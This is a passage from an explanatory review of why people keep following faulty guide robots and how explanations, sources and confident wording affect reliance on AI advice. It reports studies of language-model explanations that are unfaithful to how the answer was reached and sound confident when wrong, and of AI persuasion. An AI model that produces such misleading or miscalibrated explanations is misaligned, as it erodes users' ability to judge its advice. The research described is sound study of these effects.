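But the argument does not fit every answer. Another participant in *More Than Trust* said they would rather take a chance that the robot belonged to the organization than risk being in a fire. That person weighed two dangers and depended on the robot to reduce one of them, which is what Wagner and Arkin mean by trust. Someone with poor alternatives can still trust the option they take. Several people in the video interviews also mentioned trust unprompted, including one who was "kind of trusting" the robot because it moved like a human.

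Weerawardhana and colleagues did not measure trust with a standard questionnaire. Their studies show that people give other reasons for complying, but not that those people lacked trust. The reasons people give for an imagined decision may also be no more accurate than the answers of the 81% who said, after a staged fire, that they had trusted the robot.

### Demand characteristics in the fire experiment

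Demand characteristics are cues in an experiment from which participants can infer how they are expected to behave. The 2016 experiment contained an obvious one, because the experimenters had told participants they would follow a robot to the meeting room. When the same robot lit up in the smoke a few minutes later, participants may have assumed the instruction still applied.

In *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, a 2016 post on his security blog, Bruce Schneier wondered how a robot would compare with other authority figures, such as a man in a hazmat suit. Comments below the post are not research, but they raise the objection that people may have followed the robot for reasons other than trust. One reader thought an emergency robot that first appeared just before an emergency would look like a set-up, but expected to follow it anyway to complete the scenario. Another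 suggested that the robot had stood in for the experimenter who told people to follow it. A third bet that a flashing sign reading "THIS WAY" would have worked just as well. The experiment had no condition that replaced the robot with a sign or a person, so its results don't show whether a sign would have worked as well.

Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that several participants explained away the risk as part of the experiment, while others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. They respond mainly that people followed the robot whether or not they found the emergency realistic. They add that most participants recognized the robot's earlier mistake, so inattention on the walk does not explain why they followed it.

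There is little evidence that participants believed the fire was real. They rated its realism low, and the change in their confusion ratings in Wagner's slides is hard to interpret, because a real alarm would confuse people and so would an unexpected event in a study about finding a meeting room. The announcement from GTRI, Georgia Tech's research institute, nevertheless contrasted the experiment with earlier simulations that had lacked a realistic emergency.

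The reply about realism is only partly convincing. People who found the emergency realistic also followed the robot, which suggests that following it did not depend on disbelief. But if people who doubted the fire followed just as readily, their behaviour is weak evidence of whether they would depend on the robot with their lives at stake.

Demand characteristics are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Only two of the six people whom the robot directed to a dark room obeyed, although they were in the same kind of study and under the same pressure to cooperate. In the file-renaming experiment, more than half of the participants got out of the task although the robot told them to continue. The students who opened a dormitory door for a delivery robot did not know they were in an experiment. The wish to be a good participant probably matters most when an instruction seems reasonable, as it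 does when a robot tells people to leave a smoky corridor by a back exit.

The virtual-reality shooting described earlier reduces this pressure by giving people practice in choosing their own way out. Holbrook and colleagues still measure overtrust by how much people follow bad recommendations, so someone who followed out of curiosity would count as overtrusting. People in a headset also know that no one can shoot them. The team was therefore adding suits that stimulate the muscles and nerves, so that simulated injuries would cause real pain.

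### What 13 out of 13 can show

Even if following always reflected trust, 13 people would be too few to show that a robot's failure made no difference. If one in ten such people would refuse to follow a robot after seeing it take a circuitous route, the chance that 13 randomly chosen people all followed it would still be about a quarter (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25).

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. When everyone follows, the lower end of a two-sided interval is the rate at which a perfect score would have a probability of only 2.5%:

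p¹³ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/13) ≈ 0.75.

The interval for the group that saw the detour therefore runs from about 75% to 100%. If everyone would follow a robot that had made no mistake, seeing the detour could have lowered the share who followed by up to about 25 percentage points without the experiment detecting it.

The comparison with efficient guidance doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, because that group also had only 13 people. Even if nobody refused after efficient guidance, at least five people would have had to refuse after the detour for the difference to be statistically significant. If the detour had cut the share of people who followed the robot from 100% to 75%, an experiment of this size would have detected the drop only about one time in five. Adding the five people whose robot an experimenter had declared broken gives 18 out of 18 and raises the lower limit to about 81%,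 but it mixes two kinds of failure.

The result does rule out a very large drop in following. In the on-screen evacuation, only 24% of people followed the robot after a detour, and at that rate it would be practically impossible for all 13 people to follow. But in the later simulation with a leading robot and no crowd, the detour reduced following by 15 percentage points. A drop of that size could have occurred in the real corridor without showing up in the counts.

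Participants could also have lost more trust in the robot than their behaviour showed. Someone who trusted it less after a detour might still follow it because the way back seemed more dangerous, or out of politeness or a wish to finish the study. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* is therefore stronger evidence that people kept following the robot after a failure than that they trusted it as much as before.

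### Planning for compliance whatever its cause

Someone who follows a faulty robot into a dead end out of politeness is in as much danger as someone who trusts it. Designers of guide robots therefore have to expect that many people will follow the robot's directions, even if their reasons are unknown. However, people who followed a robot in the laboratory because they did not believe the fire was real might act differently in a real fire. They might look harder for another way out, or fear might make them follow even more readily, and staged experiments cannot show which.

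The cause matters more for preventing the mistake. Someone who follows the robot because they see no other way out needs to be able to see the exit sign, and learning how often the robot is wrong will not help them. Someone who finds it awkward to refuse a robot may already know that it is unreliable, but needs an easy way to refuse.

Weerawardhana and colleagues are interested in getting people to comply, and they leave the ethical questions this raises to further research. They suggest that where instant compliance is critical to safety, it may be expedient to pressure people so that they feel they have no choice. In a fire, this could save time if the robot is right, but it would also make people less likely to notice if the robot is wrong.

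## Why seeing a malfunction often does not change what people do

All 13 people who had watched the guide robot circle in the wrong room still went where it pointed when the alarm sounded. Researchers have proposed several explanations, mostly after seeing the result. No experiment in a real building has removed one possible cause while leaving the others in place, so most of the evidence comes from comparing studies that differ in several ways.

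Any explanation also has to account for the on-screen office study, where the share of people who followed the robot fell from 71% to 24% when it made a similar detour. A cause present in both settings cannot by itself explain why people disregarded the mistake in only one.

### Belief in the robot's knowledge and its makers

Wagner said in Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) that people seem to think robots "know more about the world than they really do". Someone who assumes that a guide robot has a floor plan or a link to the fire alarm may think a wrong turn on the way to a meeting room is little reason to doubt its choice of exit. Trust in the robot's makers could have the same effect.

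If this is the cause, people should defer most when they know least, and resist when they can check an instruction themselves. Participants in the fire experiment gave reasons of this kind afterwards. Holbrook's drone operators changed their answers more often when they were unsure, and four of the six people the robot directed to a dark room did not go in. In the maze experiments by Robinette and colleagues, one player who chose to use an efficient robot a second time said they trusted its programmers, not the robot.

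But people in the on-screen office had the same reasons to think the robot knew more than they did, and most of them stopped following it after the detour. This belief therefore better explains why people follow a robot initially than why they disregard a mistake. The reasons people give may also be unreliable. In his 2021 review, Wagner notes that recordings of evacuees' movements often conflict with what they say they did.

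### The sign and the official role

The label "Emergency Guide Robot" may have made the robot look like part of the building's safety equipment, which people don't normally think they need to check. If so, fewer people should follow a robot without the label. The best evidence for this comes from the dormitory study, where far more individuals let the robot in when it posed as a courier.

A label is not enough to keep people following a robot after a mistake, however, because the robot in the on-screen office also had signs identifying it as an emergency guide. The maze experiments offer a rough comparison. For the first maze, more players chose the plain TurtleBot in the bonus version than chose the robot with arms and evacuation signs in the emergency version. The stakes also differed, so this does not show that signs put people off, but it does not support the idea that signs attract followers.

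### Alarm and time pressure

Wagner and colleagues suggest that stress hormones may make people passive in an emergency, so they accept instructions without considering how well the robot has performed. If so, the more frightened people are, the less the robot's past errors should affect them. This would also explain why few participants noticed the exit sign.

According to Wagner, people have a fight-or-flight response only if they believe they may be in danger. Some participants in the fire experiment felt no immediate danger, so fear can't explain why they followed the robot. Guests in the Hertfordshire house also did what a faulty robot asked, in a kitchen with no alarm sounding.

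In an on-screen maze, urgency had the opposite effect from the one this explanation predicts. Players were more likely to give up on a failed robot when their survival in the game was at stake than when they were playing for a bonus. A countdown is less frightening than a fire, so real fear could still have the effect Wagner and colleagues suggest.

Time pressure may have a more limited effect. The on-screen experiments on the timing of apologies suggested that people in a hurry act on the few cues they notice. In the smoky corridor, the most obvious cue was a brightly lit robot pointing the way.

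### An error that seems irrelevant or already fixed

Wagner and colleagues suggest that participants may not have taken the robot's detour as a sign of how it would perform in an evacuation. A robot can go to the wrong room because someone gave it the wrong room number, and that mistake would not affect its route to an exit. People may also assume that a fault was temporary.

The maze experiments give some idea of how common such reasoning is. After the robot failed, 73 of 120 players chose it again. Robinette and colleagues summarized most of their comments, and some players gave more than one reason.

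| Reason for choosing the robot again | Playing for a bonus | Imagined emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 15 | 13 |
| It did better than the player could have alone | 9 | 8 |
| It would do better in the second maze | 6 | 6 |
| The player had not realized that it performed badly | 6 | 2 |
| It moved quickly | 0 | 2 |

Only 12 of these comments expressed hope that the robot would improve. Curiosity was more than twice as common, but it is a much less likely motive in a real fire. Of the 47 players who did not choose the robot again, 40 said it had performed badly, so most of them did treat the failure as relevant.

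An experimenter told five people that their robot was broken, and all five still followed it later. If people excuse a mistake because it seems irrelevant, a more general fault like this should be harder to excuse, but the five may have assumed that someone had repaired the robot. An experimenter could test this by saying just before the alarm that the robot was still broken.

### Habit and the lack of harm

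Participants in the fire experiment had already followed the robot once because the experimenters told them to. Following it again may have been the default, which people abandon only if something makes them stop and think. If so, an interruption should make people less likely to follow the robot. The group with the broken robot comes closest to testing this. They had to find the meeting room alone, but all five still followed the robot in the emergency.

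The simulations don't support the idea of a default either. In the virtual office, people had followed the robot to the meeting room, but most of those whose robot took a detour on the way later went somewhere other than where it pointed. Maze players had to decide before each maze whether to use the robot, yet at least half chose it again after it failed. The mazes had no exit sign to follow instead, which may have outweighed any effect of habit.

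Another possibility is that people ignored the detour because nothing bad came of it. It took little time, and they still reached the right room. People who judge a robot by the consequences of its errors should react more strongly when those consequences are worse. The maze results fit this prediction, because more players left the robot when its failure had killed their character than when it had cost them a bonus of up to a dollar. Robinette and colleagues report that players whose characters died in the first maze were upset, some with the robot and some with themselves. The type of failure made little difference in the emergency version, perhaps because both types used up the 60 seconds players had to get out.

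However, most people who saw the detour in the virtual office did not follow the robot afterwards, even though that detour was as harmless as the one in the building.

### A feeding robot that worked for three weeks

People in the fire experiment had only just met the robot. A household robot might work for weeks before it fails, which gives trust time to grow. In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) simulated this longer use with an imaginary cat.

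Their 110 participants, mostly students or people with academic backgrounds, were about 26 years old on average. They imagined going on a 28-day safari and leaving their cat at home with a feeding robot. Each day they could either take a jungle trip, which showed them pictures and interesting facts, or travel to a village, which meant sitting through a video of a dull car journey. In the village they could check whether the robot had fed the cat and call relatives for help if it had not. The cat could survive for two and a half days without food.

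Before the safari, participants watched a video of the robot preparing food either properly or badly, and read customer reviews that were either enthusiastic or disappointed. There were four groups, one for each combination of video and reviews. The robot then fed the cat every day until the fourth week, when it failed three days in a row. If a participant took the jungle trip on those days, the cat died.

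Participants rated their trust from 0 to 10 on a 14-item scale before the safari and after each week.

| | Before | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Average number of checks | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

The cat died in 64 of the 110 cases (58%). The rate was 51% among pet owners and 63% among non-owners, but that difference could be due to chance.

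People who watched the video of the robot malfunctioning trusted it much less at first, with an average trust of 3.5, compared with 6.5 for those who saw it work. After one week the averages were 6.8 and 7.6. The video had no significant effect on how often people checked or on whether the cat died. The cat died for 52% of those who had seen the fault and 64% of those who had not. But with about 55 people in each group, the true difference could be as large as 30 percentage points.

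The reviews mattered even less. Good reviews raised initial trust from 4.7 to 5.3, but the difference disappeared within a week. After the robot failed, people who had read good reviews trusted it less than the others did (3.0 against 3.9), possibly because they had expected more of it.

Ullrich and colleagues explain the result with a general account of how overtrust develops. Engineers test a machine for ordinary conditions, so it rarely fails in them. Each success adds a little trust, until people trust the machine beyond its abilities and start using it in conditions it can't handle. They compare this to a mother who lets go of her child's hand near a road because the child has never run into the street, when the child may never have had a reason to. The researchers also point out that skipping a check brought an immediate reward, and that people tend to look for evidence that confirms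 their beliefs.

A small change in behaviour can remove a safeguard. Checking every second day, or 3.5 times a week, would always have saved the cat. Participants came close to that rate in the first week, but by the third week they were checking only about once every three days.

They also had less evidence than three weeks of success suggests, because they saw the feeding results only on the days they checked. That comes to about eight successful feedings on average. A common rule for someone who starts with no idea of a machine's reliability puts the chance of failure next time at

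(failures seen + 1) / (trials seen + 2) = 1/10.

The cat would die only if the robot failed repeatedly. Two failures in a row would be very unlikely if failures were independent, but a feeder that jams one day will probably still be jammed the next, so a careful person would have kept checking. Even so, the cat was imaginary, and the robot had never failed before the fourth week. Ullrich and colleagues acknowledge that someone might call the design "unfair" because anyone would trust a machine with such a record.

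This kind of build-up cannot explain the fire experiment, because participants had seen the robot make only one trip. But it suggests that a guide robot that got lost on its first day could regain people's trust within a week of routine work. Trust fell by more than half when the feeding robot finally failed at its job, so participants did not ignore a failure that mattered. The number of checks rose only slightly, but the fourth-week average includes the days before the failure.

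### People who abandon an algorithm after an error

Research on forecasting seems to contradict the idea that people overlook a machine's mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, for example about how well business school students would do. The model was more accurate, but people who had seen it make forecasts, and therefore errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. People also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

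Later studies suggest that people react to an algorithm's errors rather than disliking algorithms in general. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) found no general preference for human advice, but after receiving bad advice, people reduced their reliance on a computer more than on a person. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

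People can also rely less on a robot when it fails, and they do not generally disregard a machine's failures just because it has a body. Robinette and colleagues cite experiments by Desai and colleagues in which people operating a robot typically stopped using its autonomous mode when it performed poorly. They also cite Hancock and colleagues' review of 11 papers, which found that a robot's performance was the factor most strongly associated with trust in it (a correlation of 0.34).

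People in these studies had an obvious alternative, since forecasters could bet on a human and operators could take the controls. Researchers also asked the forecasters to choose explicitly, which made them compare the options. In the smoky corridor, nobody asked participants to choose between following the robot and leaving by the door they had come in by.

The kind of task probably matters too. Forecasts are almost never exactly right, so people who watch a forecasting model see errors continually. The feeding robot could only succeed or fail at feeding the cat, and people who had seen it fail in a video then saw it succeed every time they checked, which may be why their doubts faded.

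### Why screens and buildings gave different results

Part of the gap between the simulated office and the real building was there even when the robot had guided people efficiently. In that case, 71% of people followed it in the simulation, and all 13 did in the building. Whatever made people in the building more willing to follow the robot could also have kept them following it after it made mistakes.

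One possibility is that a mistake lowered trust equally in both places but changed the decision only on screen, where the alternative was better. In the earlier worked example, seeing one failure reduced a person's estimate of the robot from about 93% to 75%. Suppose the person thinks a nearby exit sign has an 85% chance of leading to safety, while a smoky route back to the entrance has a 60% chance. These figures are invented, but they show how the choice can differ:

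| Robot's record | Robot | Exit sign on screen (85%) | Smoky way back (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistake seen | 93% | Follow the robot | Follow the robot |
| One mistake seen | 75% | Follow the sign | Follow the robot |

This explanation, which no study has tested directly, assumes that people reason the same way in both settings. It fits what people did. In the virtual office, most people who did not follow the robot took the marked exit nearby. In simulations with no sign or crowd to follow, at least half stayed with a robot that led the way, even after it had failed. In the building, few participants noticed the sign, and they would have had to go back through the smoke to reach the entrance they knew.

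A person may overlook a safe exit, or see it but be unwilling to walk through smoke to reach it. On screen, people could reach the marked exit with a few key presses. An experiment in a building could distinguish between these two reasons by making sure that some participants had read the exit sign, and by keeping the route to the exit clear of smoke for half of them.

No study appears to have compared a physical robot with an on-screen one after the same navigation error in the same evacuation. Researchers have tested the effect of physical presence only in other tasks, with mixed results. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the difference between on-screen and in-person results, because Wagner reports that people read the guide robot's signals about equally well in both settings.

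Researchers disagree about how feeling in danger affects trust in a robot. Robinette and colleagues thought their maze players were less forgiving than people in studies of odd requests because the players were focused on surviving. But people forgave the robot more readily in the fire experiment, which had smoke and an alarm, than in the mazes. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that real danger may instead increase overtrust, partly because people can share the blame with a robot if things go wrong. Both ideas are conjectures, and it would help to decide between them if the fire experiment were repeated with no smoke or alarm, so that participants just had to leave the building.

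The participants also differed, with online workers in the virtual office and mostly students in the building. In a later experiment with 14 people aged 20 to 65, most also followed a physical robot, but that robot had made no mistake beforehand. The feeding study found no significant differences between the 44 people who took part in a laboratory and the 66 who took part online, so doing so online does not necessarily change how people respond, at least when everyone sees the same videos.

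Of these differences, the quality of the alternative seems most likely to account for much of the gap. It can explain why people followed the robot more in the building, both before and after a mistake, even if they remembered the mistake and reasoned no differently about it.

### Errors during the emergency

Fewer people in the building followed the robot when its emergency instruction was plainly bad. Four of the six people it directed to the dark room did not go in, while all 18 people who had earlier seen it get lost or break down followed it. If the type of failure made no difference, a split this uneven would occur only about once in 700 times. The groups are small, and the team added the dark-room condition after the main comparison, but chance is an unlikely explanation.

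Timing may not be the reason, however, because the dark-room error not only came later than the others but was also an error in the instruction itself. Participants could see a dark room with a couch across the doorway, so they did not have to infer from an earlier walk that the robot might be wrong. A test of timing alone would have the robot make its usual detour during the alarm, circling in the smoke before it pointed to a real exit.

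The on-screen results also show that an error before the emergency can deter people from following the robot. But participants in the virtual office made their decision almost immediately after the detour, whereas those in the building filled in a survey and read an article first. This delay could have weakened the effect of the mistake, but no experiment has varied its length.

People may pay more attention to whether the current instruction looks sensible than to how well the robot has performed so far. In Salem's study, guests refused to pour juice into a plant much more often than they refused the other requests, while the robot's faults made no detectable difference. If people do judge instructions this way, they are most at risk from a wrong instruction that looks reasonable, such as directions to an ordinary corridor that leads towards the fire.

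### The causes compared with the evidence

| Proposed cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it or missing |
|---|---|---|
| The robot knows more, or its makers would not mislead people | Participants gave these reasons; unsure drone operators deferred more | On-screen participants could assume the same but left the robot |
| The sign and role look official | A delivery disguise raised entry from 19% to 76% | A labelled robot on screen still lost followers after a detour |
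| Alarm and time pressure | Few people noticed the exit sign | People who felt no danger also followed; imagined danger made maze players less forgiving |
| The error seems irrelevant or fixed | Some maze players expected the robot to improve | A similar detour put people off on screen |
| Following is the default | Participants had already followed the robot once | Five people who had walked to the room alone still followed it later |
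| The first error did no harm | Maze players were less forgiving when a failure cost them their character's life | A harmless detour put people off on screen |
| Trust builds up through repeated success | Checks on the feeding robot fell from 3.2 to 2.3 a week | People in the fire experiment had seen only one trip |
| The alternative is hard to see or costly | Most people who left the on-screen robot took a visible exit nearby | No study has varied this directly in a building |
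| The error came before the emergency | Four of six disobeyed a bad instruction during it; none of 18 did after an earlier failure | The errors also differed in kind; an earlier error was enough on screen |

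## What explanations do to reliance on AI advice given on a screen

People in the guide-robot experiments may have judged an instruction more by whether it looked sensible than by how well the robot had performed. A reason can make an instruction look sensible, and a language model can produce a fluent reason for almost anything. Most studies of how such reasons affect people use written advice on a screen, where experimenters can decide in advance which advice is wrong and count how often people accept it.

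An explanation can reduce reliance on wrong advice by giving people something to check that exposes the mistake, or increase that reliance by making the advice look competent, so that people accept it without checking. Suppose an assistant tells a visitor to take the east stairs because builders have closed the west stairs. A visitor beside the west stairs can see whether this is true, but a visitor two floors away can't, and may conclude that the assistant knows the building well.

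### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

Many early experiments found that explanations left overreliance unchanged or made it worse. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that this was because checking the explanations took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, guessing the calories in a photographed meal takes about as much work as checking an AI's guess for each ingredient.

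In their account, people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of getting the answer right. This can be written in the notation used earlier for the guide robot, where r is the chance that the advice is right and L is the loss from a mistake. If checking the explanation takes effort k and doing the task alone takes effort t, checking is the best choice when k is smaller than both t and (1 − r)L, assuming a check always reveals an error.

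Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five online studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, whose accuracy was usually set at 80%, suggested one. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

The highlighted route made no detectable difference in small and medium mazes. In large ones, which were hard to solve alone, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. A written list of moves ("left, up, right") contained the same information but was harder to follow, and people who read it accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people given no explanation. In another version, the route turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion.

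People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. If one suggestion in five is wrong, accepting every suggestion unchecked costs an average of 10 cents per maze at the higher rate but only 0.2 cents at the lower one, which hardly justifies the effort of checking.

These mazes were unusually favourable to explanations because anyone could see the flaw in every wrong suggestion. Wrong advice given in words often has no obvious flaw. For example, when the on-screen guide robot claimed that its exit was closer, participants could have checked only by comparing the routes while a timer ran down.

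### Explanations and sources for right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured the effect of explanations separately for correct and wrong answers. They had 308 adults in the United States answer eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, after showing them responses from a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers had prepared these responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search engine that uses language models. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

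| What came with the answer | Agreed with a correct answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When Theta gave only an answer, people agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test got right, so the wrong answers tended to seem more plausible.

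Averaged over responses with and without sources, an explanation raised agreement with correct answers by about 9 percentage points and with wrong ones by about 7. It therefore made people more willing to accept Theta's answers but hardly helped them tell which ones were right. It also made them less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When an answer was wrong, 65% of participants wanted to ask one if it had neither an explanation nor sources, compared with 28% if it had an explanation.

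Whether this is harmful overall depends on how often the model is right. If people responded the same way to a model that is right 95% of the time, explanations would lead them to accept about 25 more correct answers and one more wrong answer in every 300. The explanations would do more harm than good only if accepting a wrong answer were at least 25 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. That is unlikely for trivia but possible for advice about medicines or escape routes, although rejecting correct advice can also be dangerous there.

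Sources improved people's judgment more than explanations did. When a response had no explanation, adding sources raised agreement with correct answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Participants who clicked on a source link spent about two minutes on the question, compared with about one minute for those who had links but did not click. When Theta was wrong, 37% of those who clicked answered correctly, compared with 24% of those who did not. More careful people may have been more likely to click, which could explain part of this difference.

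Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link. The links in this experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages, which is not always true of sources a language model provides. Kim and colleagues warn that bad sources might even increase overreliance by making a response look more trustworthy.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One was meant to support the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, so a reader could see that the answer was wrong without knowing anything about South America. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it did not.

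This supports the idea that explanations reduce overreliance when errors are easy to find, but the effect was far weaker than in the mazes with the blue line. The contradictions also happened to occur in three questions, rather than being planted by the researchers, so other features of those questions may explain some of the difference.

### Reasons that did not produce the answer

A faithful explanation states the actual causes of a system's output. A language model's explanation is more text from the same system, and it can be a good argument for an answer without describing how the model arrived at it. Developers often train these models on people's preferences between responses, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations. This training rewards explanations that readers find convincing, whether or not they are faithful.

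In the Brazil example, the cause of the answer is known. Kim and colleagues wanted a wrong answer with a plausible explanation, so they asked ChatGPT why "yes" was the correct answer to the question of whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Their request fixed the answer before ChatGPT wrote its paragraph supporting "yes", which included the two population figures.

The answer came from the researchers' request, though a participant would naturally assume it was based on those figures. The figures also don't support the answer, because 213 million is about 49.5% of 430 million, and two-thirds would be about 287 million.

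An explanation can also be true without being faithful to the process that produced the answer. The researchers produced Theta's correct response in the same way, by asking ChatGPT why "no" was the correct answer. The explanation put Brazil's share at about 48% and rightly concluded that this is less than two-thirds, but the request had again determined the answer. People do not usually ask a model to defend an answer they have chosen for it, though Kim and colleagues note that simply asking the questions produced similar responses. They also cite several studies in which language models' explanations often did not reflect how the models reached their answers.

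The case for explanations as a safeguard is weaker when they don't reveal errors. In the mazes, the highlighted route always showed where a wrong suggestion went wrong, so anyone who checked it carefully would find the error. But nine of the 12 explanations for Theta's wrong answers contained no contradiction, so a reader who looked for one would have found nothing wrong and might have become more confident in the answer.

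Many users assume that the explanations are faithful. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine thought its responses at least partly described how it had reached its answers. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly disagreed, and one of them said that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

In a study of more than 200 people, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (*When AI Persuades*, 2026) found that participants reported almost as much trust in wrong answers with deliberately misleading explanations as in answers with ordinary explanations.

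### How certain the advice sounds

People also respond strongly to how confident a model sounds. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Rel-A.I* with a trivia game. Players saw a question and the beginning of the model's response, such as "I'm certain it's...", but not its answer. They then chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer later. They gained points for relying on a correct answer and lost points for relying on a wrong one, but the points did not affect their pay. Each of the three experiments had 50 participants.

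In the second experiment, players relied on the model about 95% of the time when it sounded certain and about 10% of the time when it sounded unsure. When it used moderately confident phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", they relied on it roughly half of the time. That share was about 5 percentage points higher when the model usually sounded unsure than when it usually sounded certain, so the effect of the same words depended on what players had come to expect from the model.

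Players also relied on moderately confident phrases more often for college mathematics (59% of the time) than for law (50%). Zhou and colleagues suggest that people may still think of computers as good at calculation. Because players never saw an answer, the experiments can't show whether these phrases increased reliance on correct answers more than on wrong ones.

Friendly greetings made the model seem much warmer but raised reliance by less than 2 percentage points on average. Impressions of competence were more closely associated with reliance. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot to act more or less warm and more or less competent. The 58 people in that part of the study rated their trust on a seven-point scale. Their ratings were about 2.3 points higher for the most competent version than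 for the least competent, and about 0.6 points higher for the warmest than for the least warm. The researchers measured only ratings, so the study does not show whether people would have followed bad advice from the competent version.

Relying on a model's confident phrases is risky because models also use them when they are wrong. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, reports that current models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average, with the most overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on the easiest ones. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, describe a 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from excerpts. It answered incorrectly 67% of the time but used phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its responses.

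Hedging more often would help only if people understood the hedges. According to research that Ulmer and colleagues review, people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance, with an average of 42%. They also take it to mean a higher chance when the consequences are worse. In one study, participants thought "possible" deafness was more likely than "possible" insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. Someone who hears that fire is "possibly" blocking a staircase may therefore think this is more likely than the speaker meant.

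### The model's confidence and what readers perceive

A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, which researchers can use to measure its confidence, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much of that confidence the text conveys. They had 301 people estimate the chance that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o were correct. Each person judged 40 answers, some to difficult multiple-choice questions and others to trivia questions.

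In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' usual explanations. They tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, especially on the multiple-choice questions. They were also poor at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, they had given the correct answer the higher confidence rating only about 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' own probabilities were higher for the correct answer in about 75% to 78% of pairs. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations did not convey.

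The other 179 people read explanations that varied in length and in how certain they sounded. Longer explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, made people more confident in an answer but no better at judging whether it was correct. Participants ranked the correct answer higher in 54% of pairs when they read long explanations, compared with 57% when they read only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." As with Theta's explanations, the extra words mainly made the answers seem more competent.

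Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model sounded certain only when its internal confidence was high. From the ratings they had already collected, they selected those in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this selection, people's confidence was closer to the models' actual accuracy, and people were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

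But this did not make participants' own answers more accurate in the multiple-choice experiments, where they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. They could recognize a doubtful answer but did not know enough to find a better one. A warning that advice is uncertain is therefore most useful to people who have another way to decide. In a smoky corridor, for example, it is little help to someone who doesn't know another way out.

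### Persuasion and compliance under time pressure

AI systems can also persuade people through argument. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

These results don't show that people would follow an AI's instructions in an emergency. Someone asked for a donation can think it over and refuse safely. A person in a smoky corridor has to act quickly, could be in danger whether or not they comply, and may comply without being persuaded. A high success rate in raising money also isn't evidence of overreliance, since a donation isn't a mistake just because an AI encouraged it.

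Time pressure could make an AI less persuasive because it leaves little time for argument. In the simulated evacuations, some people apparently did not take in even a short message that disappeared after three seconds. But time pressure also makes it harder to check what the AI says. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which superficial features of an explanation influenced people more when they had little time or knowledge. A short, plausible reason, even a false one, might therefore be more persuasive in an emergency than a detailed argument.

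Participants in Kim's experiment spent about a minute or more on each question, and sources may help only when people have that much time. Repeating the experiment with a ten-second limit would show whether sources still lead people to reject more wrong answers when they have no time to read them.

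## Whether a robot that explains itself fluently is overtrusted more

In a simulated evacuation, a robot that had just led people astray claimed to know the closest exit, and 44% followed it against a running crowd. Only 12% had followed a silent robot in the same situation. A few words can evidently persuade people to follow a robot again, at least on a screen. No experiment has yet shown whether people would overtrust a physical robot more if a language model let it explain itself fluently. The closest studies mostly measured how people rated a robot rather than what they did when it was wrong.

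### Reasons for leaving the crowd

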